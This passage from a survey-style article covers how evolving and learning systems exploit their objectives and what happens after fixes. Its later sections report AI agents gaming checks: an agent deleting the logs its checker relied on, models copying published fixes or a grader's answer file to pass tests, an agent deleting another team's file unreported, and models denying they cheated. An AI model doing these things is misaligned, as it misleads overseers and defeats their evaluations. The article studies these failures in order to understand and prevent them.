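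Larger creatures weren't necessarily more complex. Standish measured complexity in a Tierra run of 6 billion instructions by estimating how much of a genome could change without affecting how the organism interacted with others. Under a setting that favored neither small nor large creatures, genome length rose from 80 to as much as 526 instructions, but complexity didn't rise. The 80-instruction ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a 397-instruction creature that appeared halfway through the run had a complexity of about 34.

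Taylor proposes five requirements for open-ended evolution, in which new and sometimes more complex organisms keep appearing:

- individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce
- a medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions
- parents that can produce offspring more complex than themselves
- mutations that often lead from one viable organism to another
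- a continuing drive to evolve

The drive requires selection, and the traits that selection favours must keep changing. In nature, they change largely because other organisms are evolving too, or because organisms alter their surroundings or move to new ones. Taylor suggests that many artificial systems stall partly because their organisms affect each other too little. In Tierra and Avida, for example, a program can't overwrite its neighbours. This protection made long evolution possible but limited how the programs could interact.

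Taylor's list shows why a plateau alone is weak evidence about pressure. If the drive is missing, no pressure remains, but if the viable mutations are missing, selection may still strongly favour a better organism that no existing organism can produce in one step. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by inserting a hand-made improvement and seeing whether it spreads.

Designers can restart a stalled system by adding tasks. Standish notes that Avida organisms became more complex when researchers rewarded them for performing a series of arithmetic operations. This resembles replacing easy training questions with harder ones, because in both cases people choose the new direction.

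### Telling adaptation from drift

Genomes keep changing on a plateau even if selection favours none of the changes, so counting new genotypes is a poor test of adaptation. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring evolutionary activity instead. They gave each component of the system, such as a gene or genotype, a counter that goes up while the component stays in use. They and their colleagues later added a shadow population in which births, deaths and mutations happen as often as in the real one, but the organisms that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Components that persist much longer in the real population than in the shadow are probably useful.

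A simpler measure, by Droop and Hickinbotham, doesn't need a shadow. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, use it to score their simulations. If p is a genotype's share of the population, each increase adds

(new p − old p)²

to the total, and decreases add nothing. A genotype that jumps from 10% to 30% between two measurements adds 0.04. One that makes the same gain in twenty steps of one percentage point adds only 0.002. Squaring therefore gives more weight to rapid takeovers, which selection usually causes, than to slow drift. It isn't a perfect filter, because shares can also jump by chance in a small population.

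Packard and colleagues point out that researchers can collect statistics only on the kinds of things they specified in advance. If evolution starts to act on something else, such as groups of organisms, a count of genotypes may miss it. A list of off-target features has the same limitation.

Novelty, complexity and adaptation also don't have to rise together. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) tracked the evolution of one population of digital cells, which can form groups, over 101 three-hour periods. After each period, they made the most common genome compete 20 times against the population from the period before, and counted a gain in fitness only if it won at least 18 times. They disabled instructions one at a time to see which affected fitness. The population produced ten distinct body forms, but new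 forms, complexity and gains in fitness were only loosely linked and sometimes moved in opposite directions. Moreno and colleagues chose this population from 40 because its groups had an unusual shape, so it may not be typical.

In the best-known experiment on real organisms, fitness did not appear to reach a plateau, unlike in most digital experiments. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Every day, his team moved 1% of each culture to a fresh flask with the same limited supply of glucose. They also froze samples at intervals so they could later revive ancestors to compete against their descendants. After more than 60,000 generations, as Langdon notes, beneficial mutations were still appearing. The gains had become much smaller, but Lenski's team found that a curve with no upper limit fitted the fitness data better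 than one that levels off.

Fitness therefore doesn't have to plateau in a constant environment. The bacteria can keep improving at the same task because reproduction in the flask, unlike a logic problem with 64 cases, has no maximum score that they have reached. Their rising fitness is mostly evidence that the objective is still unsatisfied, and it doesn't show that pressure moved. Something closer to a move happened in one population after about 31,000 generations, when its bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks from the beginning.

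### Designs that ask only for a minimum

A designer can let every organism that meets a minimum standard reproduce, rather than rewarding organisms for doing better. In a fixed environment, this deliberately creates a plateau. Like the four viable genotypes in the three-digit example, the organisms that pass aren't ranked by selection, so they can spread out by mutation alone. Selection still favours those whose offspring are likely to pass. Without some further mechanism, the population mostly diversifies without pressure, apart from some pressure toward robustness.

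Chromaria, a world that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2014, adds such a mechanism. Its creatures have coloured bodies, and a creature can reproduce only after it finds a place whose colours match its own closely enough. It then settles there and becomes part of the landscape, where later creatures can match its colours. Soros and Stanley proposed that open-ended evolution needs a nontrivial minimum standard and new organisms that create new ways of meeting it. They also required that organisms decide for themselves how to interact with the world and that their potential complexity be unlimited.

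*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) counts Chromaria among the systems that laid the foundation for current research. Whether Chromaria relocates pressure depends on what the settled creatures do. If they only add places to settle, more kinds of creature can settle, and diversity can increase because selection has become weaker. If they cover up colours that other creatures needed, those creatures' offspring start to fail, and selection favours different bodies or behaviour. Only the second effect fits the definition of relocation.

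In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Stanley applied a minimum standard to both a population of mazes and a population of neural networks that steer through them, in a method called minimal criterion coevolution. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The method did not score how hard a maze was or how many mazes a network had solved. A single run still produced a wide variety of mazes, including increasingly complex ones, along with networks that could solve them.

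The rules create no pressure toward harder mazes. A simple maze that some network can solve is as eligible to reproduce as a complicated one. But suppose mutations are equally likely to add a wall or remove one. If the population starts with very few walls, it has little room to become simpler, so the most complex maze on record will tend to get more complex by chance. A suitable control would reject mazes at random, at the same rate as the real criterion. If complexity rose just as fast, the criterion wouldn't be driving it. In 2020 Brant and Stanley limited how many networks could qualify by using the same maze. This creates pressure toward other mazes when one becomes crowded, much like the limited resources in Avida.

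Novelty search goes further and drops the original goal. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Stanley rewarded robots in a maze for ending up far from where other robots, past and present, had ended up, measured by the average distance to the nearest of those endpoints. In a difficult maze with many dead ends, this method found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3 runs, because it drew the robots into the dead ends, and choosing parents at random succeeded in 4. Moreno and colleagues cite novelty search as evidence that diversification without adaptation can lead to adaptive results that were previously out of reach.

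The random runs show that novelty search exerts a strong pressure, rather than just producing diversity. The direction of that pressure changes whenever the robots succeed, since a place that many robots have reached is no longer novel. The pressure moves because Lehman and Stanley wrote an objective that gives a smaller reward for each repeated success. It can also run out if the robots have reached every place that the measure can distinguish.

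Michel and colleagues used similar methods to search for interesting versions of Flow-Lenia, an artificial world in which matter flows across a grid and carries its own local rules of behaviour. Their algorithm generates varied goals, such as a particular level of evolutionary activity or compressibility. For each goal, it takes the settings of an earlier world that came close, changes them slightly and runs the new world. It covered significantly more of the range of possible measurements than random search did. The researchers then reran a varied selection of worlds at six sizes and for seven lengths of time, and found organized structures larger than the original grids.

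In this work, two processes can produce novelty. The search over worlds changes direction by design, as in novelty search. Inside each world, sets of local rules can also compete when streams of matter meet, because only one set can take over that location. Michel and colleagues tried several ways of deciding the winner and chose one that favours rules suited to their surroundings, because it gave the highest evolutionary activity. One alternative picks a winner at random, in proportion to the amount of matter carrying each set. That is close to a neutral comparison, although rules can still spread under it by moving their matter well. The higher activity is therefore some evidence of adaptation within these worlds. But because the researchers selected for high activity, it is a poor guide to how long a typical world would keep producing anything new.

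## Competing agents: opponents that keep changing the objective

In Tierra, hosts and parasites each kept changing what the other needed to survive. Researchers who train competing agents create this situation on purpose, because it can keep agents learning long after they would have mastered a fixed task. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If an opponent places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

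### Why winning doesn't last

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so a winning strategy gives the loser a reason to change. If the loser finds a strategy that beats it, the old winner has a reason to change too. Leibo and colleagues call the result an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learners generate for each other by adapting. Nobody outside the system chooses the next task, whereas DAPO's designers built in the shift to harder questions.

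Autocurricula usually come from self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why this maintains the pressure to improve. In many games, the chance of winning follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, with a difference in skill in place of a difference in scores. A small gain in skill raises an agent's chance of winning most when its opponent is equally skilled and it wins half its games. With a lead of 5 on this scale, it wins 99.3% of the time, and the same gain adds only about a thirty-eighth as much. Beating a fixed opponent therefore becomes a nearly saturated objective as the agent improves. In self-play the opponent improves too, so the agent keeps winning about half its games and the pressure stays near its maximum.

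Competition can still settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In noughts and crosses, for example, two players who make no mistakes always draw, and neither can do better by changing. Leibo and colleagues expect competition to approach an equilibrium in games with few strategies. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) cites a result that one kind of learning rule converges to equilibrium when both players in a symmetric game use it. Go has far more strategies, and self-play has kept finding new ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several opening patterns that human experts use, then dropped some of them in favour of new variations.

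### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) documents an autocurriculum stage by stage. Its agents are primitive by current standards, but the paper shows roughly when each new strategy appeared and which opposing strategy it faced.

OpenAI researchers trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game. After that, at every step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Agents earned no points for moving or building things.

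| Phase | New strategy | Games played by then | What it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run | Early in training | Each other's movements |
| 2 | Hiders lock boxes together into a fort | About 25 million | Chasing |
| 3 | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million | Forts |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million | Ramps |
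| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to get onto a box, then ride the box to the fort | About 380 million | Locked ramps |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million | Riding on boxes |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from Baker and colleagues.

Every new strategy from phase 2 onward was a response to something the other team had learned to do. Riding on boxes, which OpenAI called box surfing, also relied on a flaw in the simulator. An agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held it could move both. The flaw was there from the first game, but seekers had little reason to use it while they could drag a ramp to the fort. Locking the ramps took away that easier route, so the pressure seems to have moved toward an exploit. A direct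 test would be to keep training the seekers against hiders frozen at phase 3 and check whether the seekers start riding boxes anyway.

Packt Hub lists three other surprises from the project, without saying when in training they appeared:

- When there was no penalty for leaving the arena, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it forever.
- Hiders abused the physics of contact between objects to get ramps out of the arena.
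- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

All of these would help a team win, so competition gave the agents a reason to use them, and flaws in the simulator made them possible. Fixing those flaws would block them without reducing the incentive to win. The main experiment penalized agents for going too far outside the arena, which dealt with the endless running, but the teams still had just as much to gain from any other way of winning.

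It is hard to tell when such a contest is over. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers suspected after phase 4 that the program had finished developing, but phase 5 came about 270 million games later. The reward is a poor guide because it can't show whether both teams are improving or neither is. The hiders' reward didn't rise even when they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all.

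Still, an opponent's success doesn't guarantee a new strategy. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and reduced the other random variation between games, only two phases appeared, and in some of these versions the hiders ran around using boxes as movable shields. Agents trained with much smaller batches of data never learned to lock the ramps. In a simpler arena where agents couldn't lock ramps at all, the hiders dragged the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. So the same pressure can lead to a different response or none, depending on what the environment allows and what the optimizer can find. Baker and colleagues think their main environment probably has no seventh phase.

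### Going round in circles

Competition can also keep the pressure high without producing progress. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose each new agent is the best reply to the one before it. If the first agent always plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again, just like the first. Each agent beats its predecessor, but the sequence only repeats. Leibo and colleagues describe this kind of autocurriculum as chasing its own tail.

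Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating f, and agent v's result against agent w is

f(v) − f(w)

In the cyclic part of a game, each agent's wins and losses cancel out across all possible opponents. Most games have both a cyclic and a transitive part.

In an invented game, each player has a level of skill and a style, which is rock, paper or scissors. A player's result is their skill minus their opponent's, plus 1 if their style beats the opponent's or minus 1 if it loses. Each round of training can either change an agent's style or add 0.1 to its skill. If the agent trains against its own latest copy, which plays rock, switching to paper gains 1 and practising gains only 0.1, so it switches style every round and never becomes more skilful. Against equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors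 players, the effect of any style averages zero, so switching gains nothing and the agent can improve its result only by practising.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods on Colonel Blotto, a highly cyclic game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. Self-play did much worse than training against a mixture of earlier agents. An equal mixture worked about as well as one weighted according to a Nash equilibrium. The best method encouraged agents to build on their strengths against particular opponents and ignore their own weaknesses, which produced a more diverse population.

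*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proposes that skill and cycles in games generally combine in the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that level. There are few cycles at the bottom or near perfect play, but very many in between. If this is right, learners are most likely to get stuck in cycles at middling levels of skill, and they need a larger population of opponents to get past those levels.

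### Evolving programs against all earlier winners

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested how the number of past opponents affects an arms race. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction. A process stops if it executes an invalid instruction, so warriors attack by writing such instructions where their opponents may run them. Some scatter these instructions through memory, others copy themselves widely, and others search for enemies before attacking.

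The language model GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and battles determine which survive. The search groups warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and it keeps the best warrior in each group to avoid settling on one type too early. In each round, the search evolves a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds. The new winner then joins the list of opponents and stays fixed.

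Throughout a battle, the surviving warriors share the available points equally. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. A warrior that crashes its opponent almost at once gets nearly 2, the maximum. If the warrior is scored only against that opponent, its objective is then saturated, and it gets no reward for being able to handle other opponents.

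Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-designed warriors, evolving a warrior specifically to beat each one. At least one evolved warrior beat or matched 283 of the human designs (96.3%), but a single evolved warrior beat or matched only 27.9% of them on average. Warriors the language model wrote without any evolution did far worse, beating 1.7%.

They then ran many rounds from each of 96 different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human designs. On average, winners from later rounds could beat or match a larger share of the human designs. This happened whether each new warrior faced only the latest winner, the last three or all of them. One of the best evolved warriors beat 80% of the human designs outright.

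This improvement suggests that changing opponents pushed the warriors away from tricks that work on only one opponent. But later warriors also benefited from more search, since each round could start from all the earlier winners. To separate the two effects, one could run the same total amount of search against the original opponent alone and measure how general the resulting warriors are.

With the full list of opponents, the objective changes less each round, because the latest winner is one of two opponents in round 2 but one of ten in round 10. As one would expect, the warriors' behaviour, measured by their scores against the human designs, also changed less from round to round.

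Kumar and colleagues were more surprised that separate runs became more alike despite starting from different warriors. The warriors' behaviour converged while their code remained as varied as before, much as birds and bats evolved different kinds of wing for flight. Part of the convergence may follow from better play, because two warriors that beat every opponent would have nearly identical scores. The effect was also weak. It was visible only across many runs, and the fitted curves imply that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

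The longer history also reduced the circling. Kumar and colleagues counted trios of winners in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and found 77% fewer when warriors faced up to ten earlier winners than when they faced only the latest one. We would expect this from the invented game with skills and styles.

In these runs, the list of opponents keeps growing, but the old warriors never adapt. If they kept adapting too, as in hide-and-seek, the objective might never settle.

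### Letting the evaluator evolve

The opponent can also be the grader. In the coding experiments above, the models exploited an evaluator that stayed fixed until somebody repaired it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, first published in June and revised in October, instead let AI agents and their AI evaluators improve together. (A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that doing so is beneficial.)

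The system keeps a collection of workspaces, each with code for agents that do the task, agents that evaluate the work, and an agent that edits the code. Between checkpoints, the same evaluator grades all the work. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace it by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so old and new standards don't mix.

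The fixed examples also limit how many times the evaluator can be replaced. If each comparison is exact and covers all N examples, every replacement must get at least one more right than the last, so there can be at most N replacements. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that good examples keep the evaluator accurate but also confine it to the judgements they contain.

The main result is on DeepSWE, a set of demanding software tasks. The Red Queen system's best coder passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a similar search with a fixed evaluator, a difference of only two tasks. On another coding benchmark, with 166 held-out tasks, the system passed 71.7% against 69.9%, or about three more tasks.

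It is also unclear how much the changing evaluator contributed. The benchmark's own tests graded the coder throughout, and the Red Queen system added an evolving code reviewer. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of having a reviewer from the benefit of replacing it. When the search produced its best coder, the current reviewer still accepted more than four-fifths of the patches that failed the tests, so its verdicts carried very little information. Shared code is a more likely source of benefit. The coder and reviewer shared the code affected by 83% of the accepted code changes, so work on one could improve the other.

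A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of a changing objective. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. In five of the ten searches, the researchers gradually put larger obstacles in the robot's way. They then tested whether the same agents could write rewards for jumping, a task the agents hadn't practised. All five of these searches led to jumping robots, compared with three of the other five. The researchers planned the changes in advance, though, so the experiment had no opponent.

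### Fewer exploits or different ones?

A changing evaluator could reduce exploitation, or it could just lead the agents to exploit the next evaluator's mistakes. Experiments on writing scientific papers offer some evidence. When the AI reviewer stayed fixed, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers. It agreed with the human decisions on only about 78% of its fixed examples, so a perfect score didn't mean the papers were good. With every paper accepted, the writer was no longer under pressure to change, and replacing the reviewer with a stricter one restored that pressure.

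Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a known bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The Red Queen system tested later reviewers on the AI papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and gave those reviewers higher scores for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI papers and 32% of human ones, while its accuracy on human papers fell from 84% to 80%. But the test counts every earlier acceptance as a mistake, even if the paper deserved it, so similar acceptance rates don't show that the reviewer rejects the right papers.

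The table shows how often four AI reviewers accepted papers from the best fixed-evaluator writer and from a Red Queen writer found at similar cost.

| AI reviewer | Fixed-evaluator writer | Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's prompted reviewer | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from the earlier HyperAgents project | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 29% |

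The Red Queen writer did much better with the HyperAgents reviewer, which suggests that it didn't only learn to exploit its own reviewers and that at least some of its gains are general. However, no human experts judged the papers, and all four reviewers ran on the same language model, GPT-5.5, so they may share its blind spots. The writer could have found a style that appeals to GPT-5.5 whatever instructions the reviewer is given.

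The results on mathematical proofs suggest the opposite. Three AI graders marked answers to 20 Olympiad problems. The grader that had evolved with the Red Queen prover gave full marks to 12 of that prover's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three graders gave full marks to 11 proofs from an existing hand-designed prover. Excluding the co-evolved grader's marks, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 out of 7, slightly below the older prover's 4.08.

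We would expect this pattern if the prover had adapted to its own grader's preferences. It could also mean that the co-evolved grader recognizes good proofs that the others miss, since it was the most accurate of the three on a separate set of human-marked proofs. Having people mark the 20 proofs on which the graders disagreed would be an easy way to find out.

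## Case collections and developers' reports

Most people who find a system exploiting its objective patch the score and restart the run rather than experiment on the problem, and others learn what happened next only if somebody writes it down. Two public collections gather such accounts, and some AI developers now describe their own repairs. These sources cover a much wider range of systems than the controlled experiments do, including models that few people could afford to train twice.

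### Two collections

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered anecdotes for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by posting requests to mailing lists for people who evolve computer programs and simulated creatures. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The contributors became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Some anecdotes describe scores that rewarded the wrong thing or bugs that evolution exploited. Others describe solutions that were better than anyone expected or that resembled something in biology.

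The other collection is a spreadsheet called *Specification Gaming Examples*. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind compiled it from older lists and from suggestions anyone can send in through a form. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put the number of examples at around 60, and a copy of the spreadsheet from April 2024 has 62. Each entry has a title, a short description, a credit and usually a link to the original source, but there is no column for fixes.

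Only one of the 62 descriptions covers what a system did after somebody fixed the exploit. Two more mention a fix in passing, one by a programmer who had to stop simulated creatures from gaining energy by suffocating themselves, and the other a penalty for leaving the hide-and-seek arena. The missing information often exists elsewhere. Fourteen entries credit Lehman and colleagues, who describe a fix in 11 of those cases, but the spreadsheet mentions only one of those fixes.

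Lehman and colleagues' sections on faulty scores and bugs cover 16 cases, counting related exploits in the same project as one. For eight of these, they report what happened after a fix. A new exploit appeared in three, and the problem ended in the other five, though one of those took several changes. They mention a fix in a ninth case without giving its result, and describe no fix in the remaining seven.

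### Avida organisms that stopped copying during tests

The best-documented sequence comes from Charles Ofria's work with Avida on high mutation rates. Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation separately from copying speed, so he tried to stop the organisms from copying faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

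Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

He next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that earned them extra processor time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could still gain from the task afterwards.

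Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The spreadsheet's entry leaves this out and ends with the second exploit, so a reader would think that Ofria had failed.

The first fix blocked one way of passing the test, but organisms were still rewarded for copying faster. Before the fix, performing tasks at random probably gave little advantage, because an organism could pass every time by responding to the fixed inputs. That would make this a case of relocation. But Ofria had no parallel population that kept the old test, so the random behaviour might have spread without the fix.

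More testing would have reduced the second exploit without ending it. An organism that does a task half the time would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts. One that does the task 5% of the time would pass all ten in about 60% of attempts, but would gain much less speed. Tracking the lineages worked better because it acted directly on copying speed, however an organism achieved it.

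### What followed other fixes

Peter Krčah evolved simulated creatures to jump, first scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few runs produced tall towers that scored well while standing still. Krčah changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then appeared to jump almost ten times as high. These were long poles with heavy heads. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung their feet into the air.

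Being tall helped under both scoring rules. A one-metre pole with its centre of gravity halfway up would score 0.5 m under the first rule without moving, while under the second it would score nothing until it tipped over, and then perhaps close to a metre. The fix therefore added a reward for somersaulting without removing the pressure toward height.

William Punch's team used an evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and physicists supplied the model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration, so nobody knows whether a second patch would have been enough.

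In the other five cases, the exploits ended.

| System | Exploit | Fix | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Sims's walking creatures | Tall, rigid bodies gained speed by falling over | Let each body settle before measuring its speed | Creatures evolved ways of moving under their own power |
| Sims's swimming and jumping creatures | Twitching, or knocking body parts together, gave free energy through errors in the physics | Repair the simulator | Many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics |
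| Networks learning which food is poisonous | Food and poison always alternated, so networks ignored what they saw | Randomize the order | The problem was solved |
| Robots in the video game NERO | A wiggle let them walk up walls | Repair the bug | They walked around the walls |
| GenProg, which repairs faulty programs | Programs returned an empty list as "sorted", deleted the answer files or slept to avoid a limit on computing time | Change the score or forbid the behaviour | Working repairs, "eventually" |

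The difference may be due to what the repaired score still rewarded. Once the order of the food was random, the order carried no information, so a network had to use its visual input. NERO's robots could easily learn to walk around a wall. Krčah's second score, however, still rewarded something a tall body could do without jumping. Eight cases are too few to test this idea.

Behaviour can also persist after a change for reasons unrelated to any new incentive. In Aevol, another artificial-life system, researchers first set a low penalty for organisms that released a substance that helped their neighbours, then raised it. Most populations quickly lost the genes for releasing the substance. Some kept them every time the researchers repeated the second stage from the same starting population. In those populations, the genes often shared DNA with genes for essential metabolism, so a mutation that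 stopped the release would usually damage metabolism too.

### Shaped rewards

In reinforcement learning, designers often add small rewards along the way to a distant goal, which is called reward shaping. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for staying upright and for getting closer to a target, but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI described in 2016, the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled through the same few targets and never finished the race.

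The spreadsheet doesn't tell what anyone did next in these cases, but theory shows what kind of fix would work. As Krakovna and colleagues explain, shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". That means giving every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and setting the extra reward for each move to

γΦ(new s) − Φ(old s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. For the cyclist, Φ could be minus the distance to the target. If there is no discount, γ is 1. A lap that goes 10 metres toward the target and 10 metres back then earns 10 − 10 = 0, whereas the original scheme paid 10 for every lap.

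With a discount, the terms still cancel along any route, leaving only the potentials at its two ends. Designers normally set the final potential to zero, so the shaping rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does. Andrew Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It therefore removes every incentive to exploit the shaping rewards, even in ways nobody has noticed, but any flaw in the main reward remains.

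### An agent that edited its own checker

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system is more likely to build new versions from the more successful ones. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. One change made the agent write up to three candidate solutions, run the existing tests on each and choose the best.

The researchers also tried to stop the agents from claiming to have used a tool, for example to run tests, when they hadn't. They rewarded versions that did this less often, using a checker that relied on logs written by the agent's own code. Version 96 made a real improvement, but Version 114 removed the logging, which defeated the checker without solving the problem.

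Here the correction created something new to exploit, since removing the log entries had earned nothing before the checker existed. The same search also produced a legitimate fix, so the exploit wasn't inevitable. The researchers found more cheating of this kind when they didn't hide the checking code from the system. Few case reports include even a limited comparison like this.

### How Xiaomi searched for exploits

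*MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's October 2026 report on its latest models, covers a much larger system. Many training tasks require the model to repair a bug in an old version of a real software project. The project's maintainers have usually published a fix since then, so the model can pass the tests by finding that fix. The report gives five examples.

| Project | Assigned repair | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
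| pytest | Imports that failed on Windows | Installed a newer release and read its code |
| Astropy | A misleading error message | Downloaded the current version of the file |
| Matplotlib | Hidden labels that reappeared on shared axes | Copied the latest version of the whole project |
| Django | A form field that ignored required parts | Read the history of the original bug report |
| Sphinx | An incorrect return type in the documentation | Checked which newer releases existed, a first step toward copying the fix |

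All five routes need the internet, so cutting off access blocks them all. The team cut off access, removed later versions from each project's history, and deleted leftover files that could reveal the answer. Before this training, they had also shown the model corrected examples of its earlier cheating.

The team then had a separate "hack agent" attack the prepared tasks. It tried the known exploits and looked for new ones, and found many that the team had never seen in training. The team blocked these and ran the agent again. Each round tended to reveal more weaknesses, and the team stopped only when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any task.

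That result depends on how good the hack agent was, and the model in training kept improving. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a set of demanding software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over the run. The team therefore checked samples of the model's work for new shortcuts throughout training and used what they found to repair the tasks. A grading model also set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that an answer had come from a leak. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts, but each training step had about 25,000 attempts, so even 1% would be 250 cases per step.

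Xiaomi understandably didn't repeat the main run without these defences, since this stage of training cost $2.6 million for the larger model. In a smaller comparison, it trained the smaller model on code with and without the grader, which ranked passing solutions by quality as well as rejecting leaked answers. The model trained with the grader tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the task, while the one trained without it increasingly hid errors, loosened validation checks and changed settings to suit the tests.

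Several bad habits were rarer with the grader than without it, which is evidence against the idea that closing one route simply pushes a model into others. But the grader both rejected leaks and ranked for quality, and the ranking may have mattered more. Xiaomi also gives no figures for how often each habit occurred.

### Current rates of cheating

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts on multi-step tasks that they could also do honestly. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Making the test environment more secure cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

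In one example, OpenAI's o3 had to locate certain records in a large log. It found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. With that file out of reach, the same model solved the task honestly. The benchmark checks for six kinds of exploit, so a large move from one kind to another would have shown up in the total. But nobody trained the models in the more secure environment, so the result doesn't show what the models would learn from further training there.

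Models with cheating rates near zero on the benchmark's standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A low rate may be partly due to the tasks being easy enough to do honestly.

All of those models are now old. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers newer ones. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and never filed a report.

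OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Such large differences suggest that developers can do a lot about the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan tests for. Less encouragingly, Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

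### Exploits that nobody lists

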